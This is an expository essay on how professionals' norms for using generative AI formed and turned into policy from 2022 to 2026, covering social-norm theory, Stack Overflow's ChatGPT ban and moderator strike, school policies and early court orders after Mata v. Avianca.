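# How professionals' own rules for using AI formed, and which became policy, 2022 to 2026

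## What a professional norm is, and how custom became rule before generative AI

A professional norm is an expectation shared within an occupation about how its members do their work and how they ought to do it, backed by approval or disapproval. Surgical teams, for example, count the sponges before they close a wound, and reporters call the person they are about to accuse. Practitioners often work out such norms before an employer, regulator or court makes a rule. Many began doing so at the same time after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that was free to try and needed no training. Teachers, doctors, programmers and lawyers were using it before anyone had told them how, and within weeks some programmers and schools had banned it. Over the next four years, some of the norms they improvised became policy or law, while others faded or were overridden by contrary rules.

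Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content from patterns in existing data. Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms*, stress that people operate it in ordinary language. That makes it as easy to use for a layperson who wants legal advice without a lawyer as it is for a lawyer. Chatbots of this kind run on large language models, which, as Bell and Rogers (2025) explain in *Becoming, Doing, Being*, estimate how probable a word is in its context and choose the next word partly by chance. That step doesn't check the sentence against the facts, so false content can read as fluently as true content. This is usually called hallucination, and the standard example is a court case that never happened. Searching a legal database before answering helps, but in a 2024 test that Bell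 and Rogers describe, legal research tools that did so still got some answers wrong and made some up. Anyone who signs AI-assisted work therefore has to decide whether to check it, whether to tell the client, and who is responsible for mistakes.

### What people do and what they think they ought to do

A practice is not a norm for doctors just because most of them follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of toothbrushing. Nearly everyone does it in the morning, but nobody does it because they expect others to. A norm cannot be defined as a private conviction either, because people often believe one thing is right and do another.

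The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues, according to the encyclopedia, that a norm depends on two beliefs about other people. An empirical expectation is the belief that enough of the group follows the rule. A normative expectation is the belief that enough of the group thinks people ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. People prefer to comply with a norm as long as they hold both beliefs, and may stop if they lose either one.

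Such beliefs can be badly wrong. In a 1972 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It could also happen with AI, because people can use a chatbot without anyone seeing. Even if everyone in a profession checks a chatbot's output, that shared habit is not a norm if they never mention it to each other.

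The encyclopedia also distinguishes social norms from conventions. A convention, like using the same sign language as everyone else, solves a coordination problem, and it is in a person's own interest to follow it once others do. Following a social norm usually requires some sacrifice. For example, two lawyers might share a file of AI-drafted research, and each can either check the citations they add or skip the checking. Each does best by skipping while the other checks, second best if both check, third best if both skip, and worst by checking alone. Each is therefore better off skipping whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

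Bicchieri claims that an established norm changes the ranking. Given the right expectations, each lawyer now likes it best when both check, second best when both skip, and third best when only the other checks. Checking alone is still the worst. Each lawyer now does better by doing what the other does, so both checking and both skipping are stable outcomes. A lawyer who knows the norm can still drop it after concluding that nobody else checks.

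### From habit to enforced rule

If one lawyer, out of caution, looks up every case a chatbot supplies, that is a habit. It becomes a norm once colleagues do the same and think less of a lawyer who doesn't. Codification happens when somebody writes the norm into a text with some authority, such as a project policy, an ethics opinion, a court rule or a statute. Enforcement happens when a judge fines a lawyer who did not check. The order can vary, since a legislature can write a rule with no custom behind it, and many written rules are never enforced. Override happens when an employer, a platform, a court or a legislature replaces a practitioners' norm with a contrary rule.

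The best-known account of how norms follow such a path comes from a paper in international relations, Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which describes three stages. In the first, committed people called norm entrepreneurs persuade a critical mass to adopt a norm. In the second, a "cascade," others imitate the early adopters because they feel pressure to conform, want legitimacy, or want to think well of themselves. By the third, the norm is so familiar that nobody argues about it. For example, it took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, for twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, to adopt women's suffrage. Some forty-eight countries adopted it in the next twenty years.

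According to Finnemore and Sikkink, writing a norm down settles what counts as a violation, which adherents often disagree about, and sets out how they are to coordinate their disapproval. They think most norms need to be written down before they can reach a tipping point, though suffrage spread widely without this. They also insist that a new norm always competes with older ones, and that many new norms never reach the tipping point. Their evidence concerns states, so applying it to lawyers or programmers is an analogy. But the point about competition fits professions well, since a lawyer who opened ChatGPT in 2022 already had duties of candour and confidentiality.

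### How a group settles on a convention nobody chose

Agreement can come from an authority that imposes it or from many people dealing with one another, as Baronchelli (2017), a mathematician at City, University of London, puts it in *The Emergence of Consensus*. The standard model of agreement without an authority is the naming game. Baronchelli (2017) gives the rules in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*:

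- Everyone starts with an empty list of names for some object. At each step two people meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
- The speaker says a name picked at random from their own list, or invents one if the list is empty.
- If the hearer already has that name, both cross out every other name they hold. If not, the hearer adds it.

Suppose four colleagues need a label for documents that a chatbot helped to draft. Nobody is in charge, and they meet only in pairs.

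| Meeting | What happens | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana invents "AI-assisted" and says it to Ben | assisted | assisted | none | none |
| 2 | Carla invents "machine draft" and says it to Dev | assisted | assisted | draft | draft |
| 3 | Ben says "AI-assisted" to Carla, who adds it | assisted | assisted | draft, assisted | draft |
| 4 | Dev says "machine draft" to Ana, who adds it | assisted, draft | assisted | draft, assisted | draft |
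| 5 | Carla happens to say "machine draft" to Ana, who knows it | draft | assisted | draft | draft |
| 6 | Ana says "machine draft" to Ben, who adds it | draft | assisted, draft | draft | draft |
| 7 | Dev says "machine draft" to Ben, who knows it | draft | draft | draft | draft |

After seven meetings everyone uses "machine draft", and nothing in the rules can change that afterwards. None of the four chose it for the group. At the fifth meeting Carla knew both labels and could as easily have said "AI-assisted". Three of the four would then have supported that label, and it would probably have won.

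A single encounter shows why small leads grow. Suppose a person who knows only name A meets a person who knows both A and B, and each is equally likely to speak. If the first person speaks, both end up with only A. If the second speaks, they are equally likely to say A, which has the same result, or B, which the first person then learns as a second name. A therefore gains three times out of four. This is why the larger faction always wins when only two names compete in a large population where anyone can meet anyone. The number of meetings needed to reach consensus grows roughly as the population to the power 1.5, so a group twice as large needs about 2.8 times as many meetings, but only about 1.4 times as many per person.

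People behave much like this in paid experiments. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) recruited participants online and showed each group a picture of a face. In every round the software paired people up, and both typed a name for the face without seeing the other's choice. Each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. Afterward, participants saw only their partner's answer. They did not know how many others were playing and were not rewarded for agreement across the whole group.

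Whether a group settled on one name depended on who could meet whom. In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, one name had spread to more than 60% of players by round 12 and to all of them between rounds 20 and 22. The result held with 48 and 96 players. Where each person met only the same four neighbours, pairs began matching sooner, but different names took hold in different parts of the network. The most common name reached a third of players on average, and no group-wide convention formed in the time allowed. If this carries over to working life, where teachers mostly talk to teachers in their own school, different local rules would probably form long before a common one.

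In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) then asked how many people it takes to overturn an established convention. They put 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30 and let each group settle on a name, then added confederates who always used a rival name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, only 6% of the other players on average were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up 25% or more, a majority adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

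People have since applied the 25% figure more widely than the experiment supports. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect it to be universal. In their model, the threshold rises with the number of past encounters people remember, and somewhat further if people are attached to the old convention. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) collects estimates from 3.5% to 40%. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), language models play the naming game with each other, and it takes a larger minority to replace a name the models already favour.

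A bigger difficulty is that the players were coordinating, and they lost nothing by matching a partner. Agreeing on a label for AI-assisted documents is a similar problem. Checking every citation and telling a client that a chatbot wrote the first draft are different, because they burden the person who does them. The experiments are good evidence that a shared practice can appear without anyone imposing it, but much weaker evidence that a burdensome one will.

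*Shaping new norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2024) applies this research to AI. In models, experiments and language data, competing conventions may coexist for a long time before one quickly displaces the rest. New AI norms may therefore arrive suddenly and without early signs. The convention that wins need not be the best one, since differences in usefulness may matter little unless they are very large. Baronchelli's example is the custom in scientific publishing of declaring that ChatGPT polished the text. No rule requires authors to declare a human proofreader, so if the custom becomes established, it will mostly burden people who are not native speakers of English.

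AI also changes much faster than norms usually form, Baronchelli argues, and a group may still be deciding how to treat one generation of tools when the next arrives. Hurried legislation may not solve this problem. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns and required a person to carry a red flag in front, and Parliament took 31 years to repeal it.

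### Why institutions copy each other

Organisations also shape professional norms, because most practitioners work in schools, hospitals, firms or courts that watch one another. In *The iron cage revisited*, an essay from 1983 reprinted in 2000, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow so alike even while each tries to change. They named three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other bodies that an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to imitate others when nobody knows what works, because copying a respected neighbour takes little effort and is easy to defend. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members train in similar places and carry the same ideas from job to job.

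In early 2023, universities had strong reason to copy one another's rules on chatbots, because their students already had the tools and they could not wait for evidence. Baronchelli points out that institutions in this position write rules for the technology as it is that month, and that a student may then meet contradictory rules during one education. The variety could be useful if universities tried different approaches and the better ones spread. But the standard may instead come from whichever university moved first or has the most prestige, leaving most of the expertise at the others unused.

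When institutions copy each other's rules, a count of policies can overstate how many of them judged the rule for themselves. If a hundred universities have the same rule on ChatGPT but ninety-five copied it from the other five, only five made a judgement, and perhaps none of those five had evidence for it.

### The professions' claim to control their own work

Doctors and lawyers have an accepted right to set their own standards, which most occupations lack. In 1970, the sociologist Eliot Freidson defined a profession as an occupation dominant enough to control "the determination of the substance of its own work", in a passage quoted in *The Professional Dominance Perspective Revisited*. A profession keeps that position by persuading everyone else that its members are unusually trustworthy. In a later book, *Professionalism, the Third Logic*, Freidson treated professional control as a distinct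 way of organising work, an alternative to markets, where customers decide, and to bureaucracy, where managers do.

Bell and Rogers describe lawyers' arrangement with the state as a "regulative bargain". Lawyers accept long training, ethical duties and discipline, and in return get a protected field of work, status, and the power to admit and expel their own members. Lawyers also run many of the bodies that write the rules, so a norm that starts among them can become a formal rule in few steps. Programmers have no equivalent bargain, since most countries let anyone write software for a living. A norm among programmers has to become a rule some other way, such as through the policy of a particular project or employer.

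Andrew Abbott, another sociologist, added that professions defend their territory, which he called jurisdiction, against rivals. As Faulconbridge and colleagues summarise his 1988 study, a profession's jurisdiction rests on its members' claim to the expertise needed to diagnose a client's problem, reason about it and treat it. Software that drafts a contract or suggests a diagnosis encroaches on all of that work. A profession's AI rules may therefore protect clients, the profession's hold on its work, or both, and a rule's text will not always show which. For example, requiring a qualified person to review the output is a sensible precaution against hallucination, but it also preserves work for qualified people.

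### Custom before the courts, and a custom that became policy

Professions control their own rules only as long as courts and legislatures tolerate it. In two American cases, judges declined to take a group's custom as the measure of reasonable care. By contrast, a government adopted what practitioners had drawn up at a scientific meeting.

In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and T.J. Hooper were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs that heard them had taken shelter. The two captains missed the warnings because the radio receivers on board, which were their own property, did not work. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, and the other owners left it to their crews.

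In 1932 a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent practice, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts ultimately decide what care requires. The trial judge had thought radios almost universal on coastal tugs, while Hand saw no settled custom in either direction, though lawyers cite the T.J. Hooper as the case where a court held an industry's custom too low. Captains had begun carrying radios on their own initiative, their employers had made no rule about it, and the court turned the captains' habit into a legal duty for the owners.

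In Helling v. Carey (1974), the Washington State Supreme Court went further, because the custom in that case was clear. Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists since 1959, and they blamed her eye trouble on contact lenses. They first tested her for glaucoma in 1968, when she was 32 and had already lost most of her peripheral vision. Expert witnesses on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, among whom the disease affected about one in 25,000. The court still found the doctors negligent, because the test was inexpensive and harmless and the damage from glaucoma was permanent. The judges quoted Hand on customs that lag, but said little about the consequences of false alarms if every young patient took the test.

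The state legislature responded to that override in 1975 with a statute that tied malpractice back to the skill and care that others in the same profession exercise. Four years later the same court ruled that the statute had left the Helling principle standing. Courts elsewhere mostly kept treating medical custom as the test of care, so the case is evidence that a court can overrule a profession, but weaker evidence that courts often do.

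Molecular biologists moved early to restrict their own research. By 1974 they could splice genes from one organism into another, and some of them worried about what might escape from the laboratory. A group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone the riskiest experiments until they could meet. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They recommended matching precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, with more secure laboratories and weakened microbes for riskier work. They also recommended postponing the most dangerous experiments.

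The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 built on the same idea of graded containment. It helped that the scientists were few and largely knew one another, and that a single agency paid for much of their work and could make compliance a condition of its grants. It also helped that they had focused on laboratory safety and left aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The agency loosened the guidelines over the following years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been excessive. But it could enforce them only through its funding, so a company that took no federal money could choose whether to follow them.

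## The first improvised rules among programmers and teachers, December 2022 to summer 2023

Programmers had a written rule five days after ChatGPT appeared, from Stack Overflow, a website where they answer each other's questions and readers vote the answers up or down. Stack Overflow is the busiest of about 170 sites in the Stack Exchange network. One company owns them all, but each covers its own subject and sets many of its own rules. Users who collect enough votes gain powers such as editing and closing other people's posts. Volunteer moderators, mostly elected by the users, rank above them and can delete posts and suspend accounts.

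On December 5, 2022, Stack Overflow's moderators announced a "temporary" ban on posting text written with ChatGPT. Their reasoning, quoted in ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, was mostly about the labour of checking answers. Too few of ChatGPT's answers were correct, but they looked right, and anyone could easily produce one without knowing the subject. People were posting them by the thousand, and finding the mistakes often took a careful reading by someone with expertise. The volume of posts had "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure".

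This explains why the moderators banned the tool instead of asking people to check what it produced. They said they would punish users for posting ChatGPT's text even if the post was otherwise acceptable. That was unfair to anyone who had carefully checked a good answer, but if the rule had only required checking, the moderators would have had to work out whether each user had done it, post by post.

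The company decided against a network-wide ban and left the choice to each site. By April 2023, eighteen communities had announced bans, according to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026). Stack Overflow's announcement had a net score of 3,677 votes by June, which is unusually good evidence of other members' approval. In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a thread on the Python programming language's forum, a member pointed to Stack Overflow's ban and asked whether to copy it or judge AI answers case by case. Open-source projects took up similar questions about code in the following years.

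### The company's instruction and the strike

On May 29, 2023, a US public holiday, the company told moderators in a private forum to stop relying on AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. The next day Philippe Beaudette, its vice president of community, published a version that asked for very strong evidence before anyone suspended a user. Moderators told DevClass, a news site for software developers, that the private text went much further but that they were not allowed to publish it. Mithical, a moderator on three of the network's smaller sites, explained in IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* that the bans stayed in place, but the company had forbidden moderators to enforce them in almost all cases.

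Beaudette argued that the detectors had an alarming rate of false positives, and that suspensions of new users had risen sharply where moderators used them. The worry about detectors was reasonable. OpenAI had released a detector in January 2023 that, by the company's own figures, caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If ChatGPT wrote 20 of every 100 answers on a site, such a detector would flag about five of those 20 and about seven of the 80 that people wrote, so most accusations would be wrong.

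The moderators replied that they knew this and mostly relied on other signs, such as patterns in a user's behaviour. Zoe, a moderator on Stack Overflow, told DevClass that the company had shown detectors were biased, but not that moderators had suspended the wrong people. The dispute depended on how many suspensions were mistaken, and neither side published a figure that could settle it. The two sides also wanted different things from the site. Its traffic was falling, and about a tenth of the company was working on generative AI features. Zoe said the volunteers cared about answer quality and generally considered traffic the company's problem.

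The strike began on June 5. Mithical recalls in *special thanks to mithical*, a post on the network's literature site, that volunteers edited the open letter together and reused software from a 2019 protest to publish it. By June 9 the letter had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of over 100 of the network's 538 moderators. Beaudette first put the strikers at 11% of moderators and later at 22%. Even the higher figure understates their strength, because they included 15 of the 24 active moderators on Stack Overflow, where unreviewed posts pile up fastest. The volunteers who ran the network's main spam detector also turned it off, and Mithical said spam often stayed up for half an hour or more.

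The strike was about more than AI. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025), in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, analysed 2,070 messages about the dispute and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Many interviewees brought up 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator without warning or a clear explanation, and several other moderators resigned in protest. One former moderator thought there would have been no strike if the AI problem had come up in 2015. The company had also stopped publishing its regular bulk copies of everything users had written, which users regarded as common property. The interviews took place more than a year after the strike, so hindsight may have simplified the accounts, but messages written during the strike contain the same complaints.

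Three negotiators from each side met on a private chat server and reached agreement on August 2. Strikers then voted to stop, by 50 to 0 among moderators and 130 to 7 in a poll of the wider community, and the strike ended on August 7. The main terms were these:

- The company withdrew the May instruction. Under the interim policy that Stack Exchange announced, moderators could act on one "strong" sign that a post was AI-written, or on several "weak" ones. They did not have to file this evidence each time, but had to be able to produce it if the company asked. There were some signs the company would not accept at all.
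- The list of signs stayed secret. The moderators asked for this, so that people could not write around it.
- Moderators got a set period to review changes to the policies that bind them, and a procedure for cases where the company itself seemed to have broken its agreement with them.
- The company agreed to keep publishing the bulk copies, though, as DevClass reported, it kept the option of charging firms that build language models.

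Beaudette also apologised for the wording of the earlier policy, though the agreement had not required him to. One moderator commented on the announcement that, apart from the length of suspensions, things were largely back to how they had been. That's mostly right, but moderators now had to base their judgements on kinds of evidence the company had approved. A later draft of the network's help pages, *Proposed changes to Help Center articles*, lets users post AI-generated text if they credit it properly, unless an individual site forbids it. The volunteers' ban remained a local rule and never applied to the whole network.

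### Whether the ban changed what people posted

*Unraveling the Impact*, by Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues, is the most direct study of Stack Overflow's ban and was published in the journal Information Systems Research. It uses a method called difference-in-differences to compare Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit forum where people ask similar questions. If the average answer on Stack Overflow gained five votes after the ban while the average on Reddit gained two, the ban's estimated effect would be three votes. This works only if the two sites would have followed the same trend without the ban.

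After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex in language and more positive in tone compared with those on Reddit, and they got more upvotes. The wording of questions did not change noticeably. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and a supplementary analysis suggests that fewer newcomers contributed. Estimates in the online appendix to *Unraveling the Impact* show a somewhat larger fall in answers among users with a high reputation, so beginners pasting chatbot answers do not account for the whole decline.

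The appendix's estimates compare the same users before and after, which suggests that people changed how they wrote and that the average didn't rise only because bad answers were deleted. Borwankar and colleagues think contributors wanted to show that they knew things a machine didn't. To test this, they asked 440 people to imagine answering a question on a forum that had just prohibited AI, and to rate how their behaviour would change on a scale from −2 to 2. The average was 0.62 for effort, 0.38 for friendliness and only 0.11 for depth of knowledge. These ratings are guesses about an imaginary forum, and few people will say they would try less hard. Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023, which the team studied as a second natural experiment, is better support.

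The fall in posts is harder to attribute to the ban, because ChatGPT had come out five days earlier and programmers could now ask it instead. A research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that activity on Stack Overflow dropped 16% after the release, relative to sites whose users had less use for ChatGPT or less access to it, and that the gap reached 25% by the end of May 2023. Comparing Stack Overflow with Reddit removes some of this effect, because Reddit's programmers had ChatGPT too. But some of it likely remains, because ChatGPT probably drew more people away from Stack Overflow, which specialised in the short factual questions a chatbot handles best.

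Studies of the wider network disagree. Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, found that bans lowered the number and quality of questions and answers, and that fewer questions were resolved. They suggest that the human answers that replaced the AI ones were worse on average. Ma and colleagues instead found 13% more questions after a ban and no change in the number of answers per question. The share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 17%. Both changes came from communities on subjects like language and the arts, and they found no significant effect in science and technology.

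The two studies may conflict because they cover different communities. Ma and colleagues describe Wang and Zheng's data as dominated by Stack Overflow. Their own comparison can't include Stack Overflow, which had thousands of questions a day, because no community in it had more than about 525 a week. Ma and colleagues also have the only direct evidence here on compliance. A detector classed 3.6% of the answers in their sample as AI-written, and after the bans that share fell sharply in the communities with bans and rose slightly elsewhere. Detectors make the errors Beaudette complained of, but ordinary errors would not make two groups that started at about the same level diverge. Some users may have learned to disguise their text. The bans probably did reduce AI answers, though it is less clear whether readers were better off.

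### New York City blocks ChatGPT, then changes its mind

Schools had a different problem, because a student could hand in a decent essay written by a chatbot and learn nothing. In early January 2023, New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices, as Los Angeles had done in December. A spokeswoman for the New York department cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the content. The block also kept teachers from using ChatGPT in class on school computers, unless their school asked for access to teach about the technology. Students could still use it on their phones or at home, where they write most of their essays.

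On May 18 the schools chancellor, David Banks, announced the reversal in an essay for the education news site Chalkbeat. He defended the early caution but wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked how the technology could help students and teachers. He added that students would work in a world where they needed to understand it. Officials had talked to people in the technology industry in the meantime, and some of the city's teachers were already giving lessons on AI and its ethics. Banks promised to give schools examples of successful use and a way to share what they learned.

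None of these reasons concerns whether the block had worked. The department does not seem to have published any measurement of cheating or learning under the block, and measuring either would have been difficult because the block never covered the places where most cheating would happen. Officials had come to see the schools' role as preparing students for the tool rather than keeping them away from it. Banks could cite the teachers' lessons in support of this change, though we can't tell from his essay how much they mattered compared with the advice from industry. Other districts and universities went through similar changes over the next three years.

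### Teachers write their own rules

Most instructors could not wait for this. University courses were about to start in January 2023, and a lecturer has to hand out a syllabus, the document that sets out a course's readings, grading and rules. Many added a paragraph on AI. Lance Eaton, who worked on digital teaching at College Unbound, a small college in Rhode Island, opened a shared online document where instructors could post their paragraphs and copy from others. The statements fall into three main types:

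- **Ban.** All work must be the student's own, and the instructor treats text from a chatbot as plagiarism.
- **Permission with disclosure.** Students may use AI if they say so. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school in Pennsylvania, went further and expected students to use it. They were to assume that any fact or number it gave was wrong unless they knew or could check it, and they answered for its errors. At the end of each assignment they had to explain what they had used AI for and which prompts they had typed.
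- **Free use.** Students may use a chatbot as they would a spellchecker, without mentioning it, and the instructor grades whatever they hand in.

Many statements mixed these approaches, for instance by allowing AI for brainstorming but forbidding it for the final text. Mollick's combined a disclosure rule, a duty to verify and human accountability in one paragraph, months before the first judge asked something similar of lawyers. A ban is easier to understand, but it leaves the instructor to prove who wrote an essay, using the same unreliable detectors that caused trouble on Stack Overflow. A disclosure rule also depends on students' honesty, but it gives them less reason to lie because they aren't penalized for admitting they used AI.

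A collection like Eaton's makes it easy for instructors to see what others have written, which in theory helps a shared norm form. But it is poor evidence of what most teachers did, because people who post their rules in public are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. A syllabus also doesn't show whether students followed its rules. At that point, instructors had written many rules, some of them contradictory, but teachers in general had no shared expectation.

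Teachers of younger children rarely hand out a syllabus, and much of what they had to settle was their own use of AI. *Initial Moves*, a study presented at a conference in Los Angeles in April 2026, is based on long interviews with staff at one elementary school in a diverse urban area. The study argues that when no policy exists, teachers take "initial moves" rather than wait for one. These are early steps by which they claim professional jurisdiction, the right to decide how AI fits into their work. To settle which uses are legitimate, they look to colleagues and to their idea of what a good teacher does.

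Interviews at a single school can show that this happens and how the people involved explain it. They are also a good way to find out whether teachers share an expectation or just have similar habits, because a researcher can ask each teacher what the others would think. They cannot show how common the process is, since a close-knit staff may well produce shared rules that a divided one would not. Confirming that teachers followed the norms they described would take observation or records of use. Staff who look back on a confused period may also make their decisions sound more deliberate than they were.

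### Who could enforce the rules, and who could overrule them

The Stack Overflow moderators' rule was much closer to a law from the beginning than teachers' rules were. Thousands of members of the public site had endorsed it, and moderators could delete a post within minutes and suspend whoever wrote it. Teachers could lower a grade or report a student for misconduct, but they had to act alone, usually with weaker evidence, and their students had never voted on the rules.

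Both groups worked at someone else's discretion. The company had given moderators their powers and could take them back with one message, as it did in May. New York's officials could block ChatGPT on every school computer in the city without the teachers' agreement. But the officials had less reach than the company, because they controlled the school network but not what students did at home. A teacher's rule about essays could stay in force during the block and after it, and it mattered most where the block did not apply.

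New York's officials changed their minds without a strike or negotiation. Stack Overflow gave way after volunteers withheld, for two months, unpaid work that the company needed. The volunteers could do this because they were organised, had a grievance older than ChatGPT and risked no wages. Few professionals are in that position. A teacher who refuses to work can lose pay or a job, and so can a programmer whose managers have decided how staff will use AI.

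## Invented court cases and the first judges' orders, 2023 to 2024

Lawyers help write many of their own rules, but by the spring of 2023 they had not agreed on any for chatbots. Then a lawsuit over an injured knee became national news, and within days individual judges began writing rules on AI in court filings.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. His lawyer was Steven Schwartz of Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, a New York firm that mostly worked in state courts. Avianca moved the case to a federal court where Schwartz was not admitted to practise, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, put his name on the papers while Schwartz kept doing the work. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, because a treaty on international air travel gives passengers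 only two years to sue.

Schwartz wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing it. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family. He thought it was a "super search engine". In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), the trial judge, P. Kevin Castel, reconstructed what followed and included the prompts. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue his point, and it did so without citing any cases. When he asked for case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases, it made them up.

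LoDuca signed the brief on March 1 under penalty of perjury. He had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded their brief without reading it to Schwartz, who read it and later testified that he had thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get. Neither man withdrew LoDuca's brief.

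Castel could not find the cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got an extra week by telling the court that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. He then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with eight of the nine decisions attached. ChatGPT had invented six of the eight. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and another cites itself as a precedent.

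On May 25, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished, Schwartz admitted what had happened. He attached screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and it answered yes. At first he suggested that the chatbot had misled him, but twelve days later he said that when he asked, he had already suspected that the case was fake.

### What the lawyers were punished for

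Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who signs a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The duty continues for as long as the lawyer stands by the paper. Castel had no rule on AI to apply and did not make one, and he wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool.

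Because Castel had raised the matter himself, precedent in his circuit required him to find bad faith rather than just carelessness. He found it in both men. LoDuca had signed without making any inquiry and had lied about the vacation. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. He had also told the court that ChatGPT supplemented his research, when it was the only source of his main arguments. Castel added that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April.

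On June 22 Castel jointly fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He didn't order an apology, because a compelled one would not be sincere. The fine was small because Rule 11 limits sanctions to what is needed to deter a repeat, and Castel took into account the publicity, the lawyers' remorse and the training their firm had arranged.

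Avianca's lawyers exposed the invented cases in two weeks by looking up the citations, as lawyers routinely do with an opponent's brief. But the profession's existing habits had not kept those cases out of the brief. Schwartz testified that he never thought a case could be made up, and no colleague seems to have warned him.

### The first standing orders

The New York Times reported the story on May 27, as Grossman, Grimm and Brown recount in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023). Three days later, and more than three weeks before Castel's ruling, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal trial court in northern Texas issued the first standing order on AI, an instruction that applied to every case before him. Everyone who appeared in his court had to file a certificate at the start, promising either that generative AI would not draft any part of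 their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. Starr would strike from the record the filings of anyone who did not file the certificate.

Starr gave two reasons, as summarised by the law firm Ropes & Gray for its clients: the programs "make stuff up", and they lack the sense of duty, honour and justice that binds a lawyer. He thought them useful for form divorces and for pointing out possible errors in a document, but not for legal briefs. Anyone who believed a particular program was accurate enough could ask him for an exception.

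By June 8 three more federal judges had issued orders, and two Canadian courts followed before the end of the month. The orders that appeared over the next half year fall into five types:

| Type | Example | What lawyers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes, Illinois, June 2023 | Name any generative AI tool used for research or drafting, and say how they used it |
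| Certification of checking | Judge Brantley Starr, Texas, May 2023 | Promise that a person will check AI-drafted text, or that there will be none |
| Protection of confidential information | Judge Stephen Vaden, Court of International Trade, June 2023 | Certify that using the program did not reveal confidential business information |
| Prohibition | Judge Michael Newman, Ohio | Use no AI, except for information from legal search engines |
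| Reminder | Judge Iain Johnston, Illinois, December 2023 | Follow the existing rules on filings and on exchanging evidence |

Many judges combined these. Vaden also wanted lawyers to name the program and mark the passages it had helped to write. Judge Michael Baylson of Pennsylvania, the second to act, told lawyers to disclose any use of AI in preparing a filing and to certify that they had verified every citation. Because he wrote "AI" and not "generative AI", his order could also cover the software that lawyers had used for years to sort documents.

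Some courts set different rules for lawyers and for people representing themselves. *Standing Orders* (Brown, Walters and colleagues, 2024) describes a ban on AI in eastern Missouri that covered only people representing themselves. In eastern Texas, a local rule barred them from using generative AI but let lawyers use it if they checked the results. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that the judges in western North Carolina jointly required lawyers to certify with every brief that it was prepared without AI.

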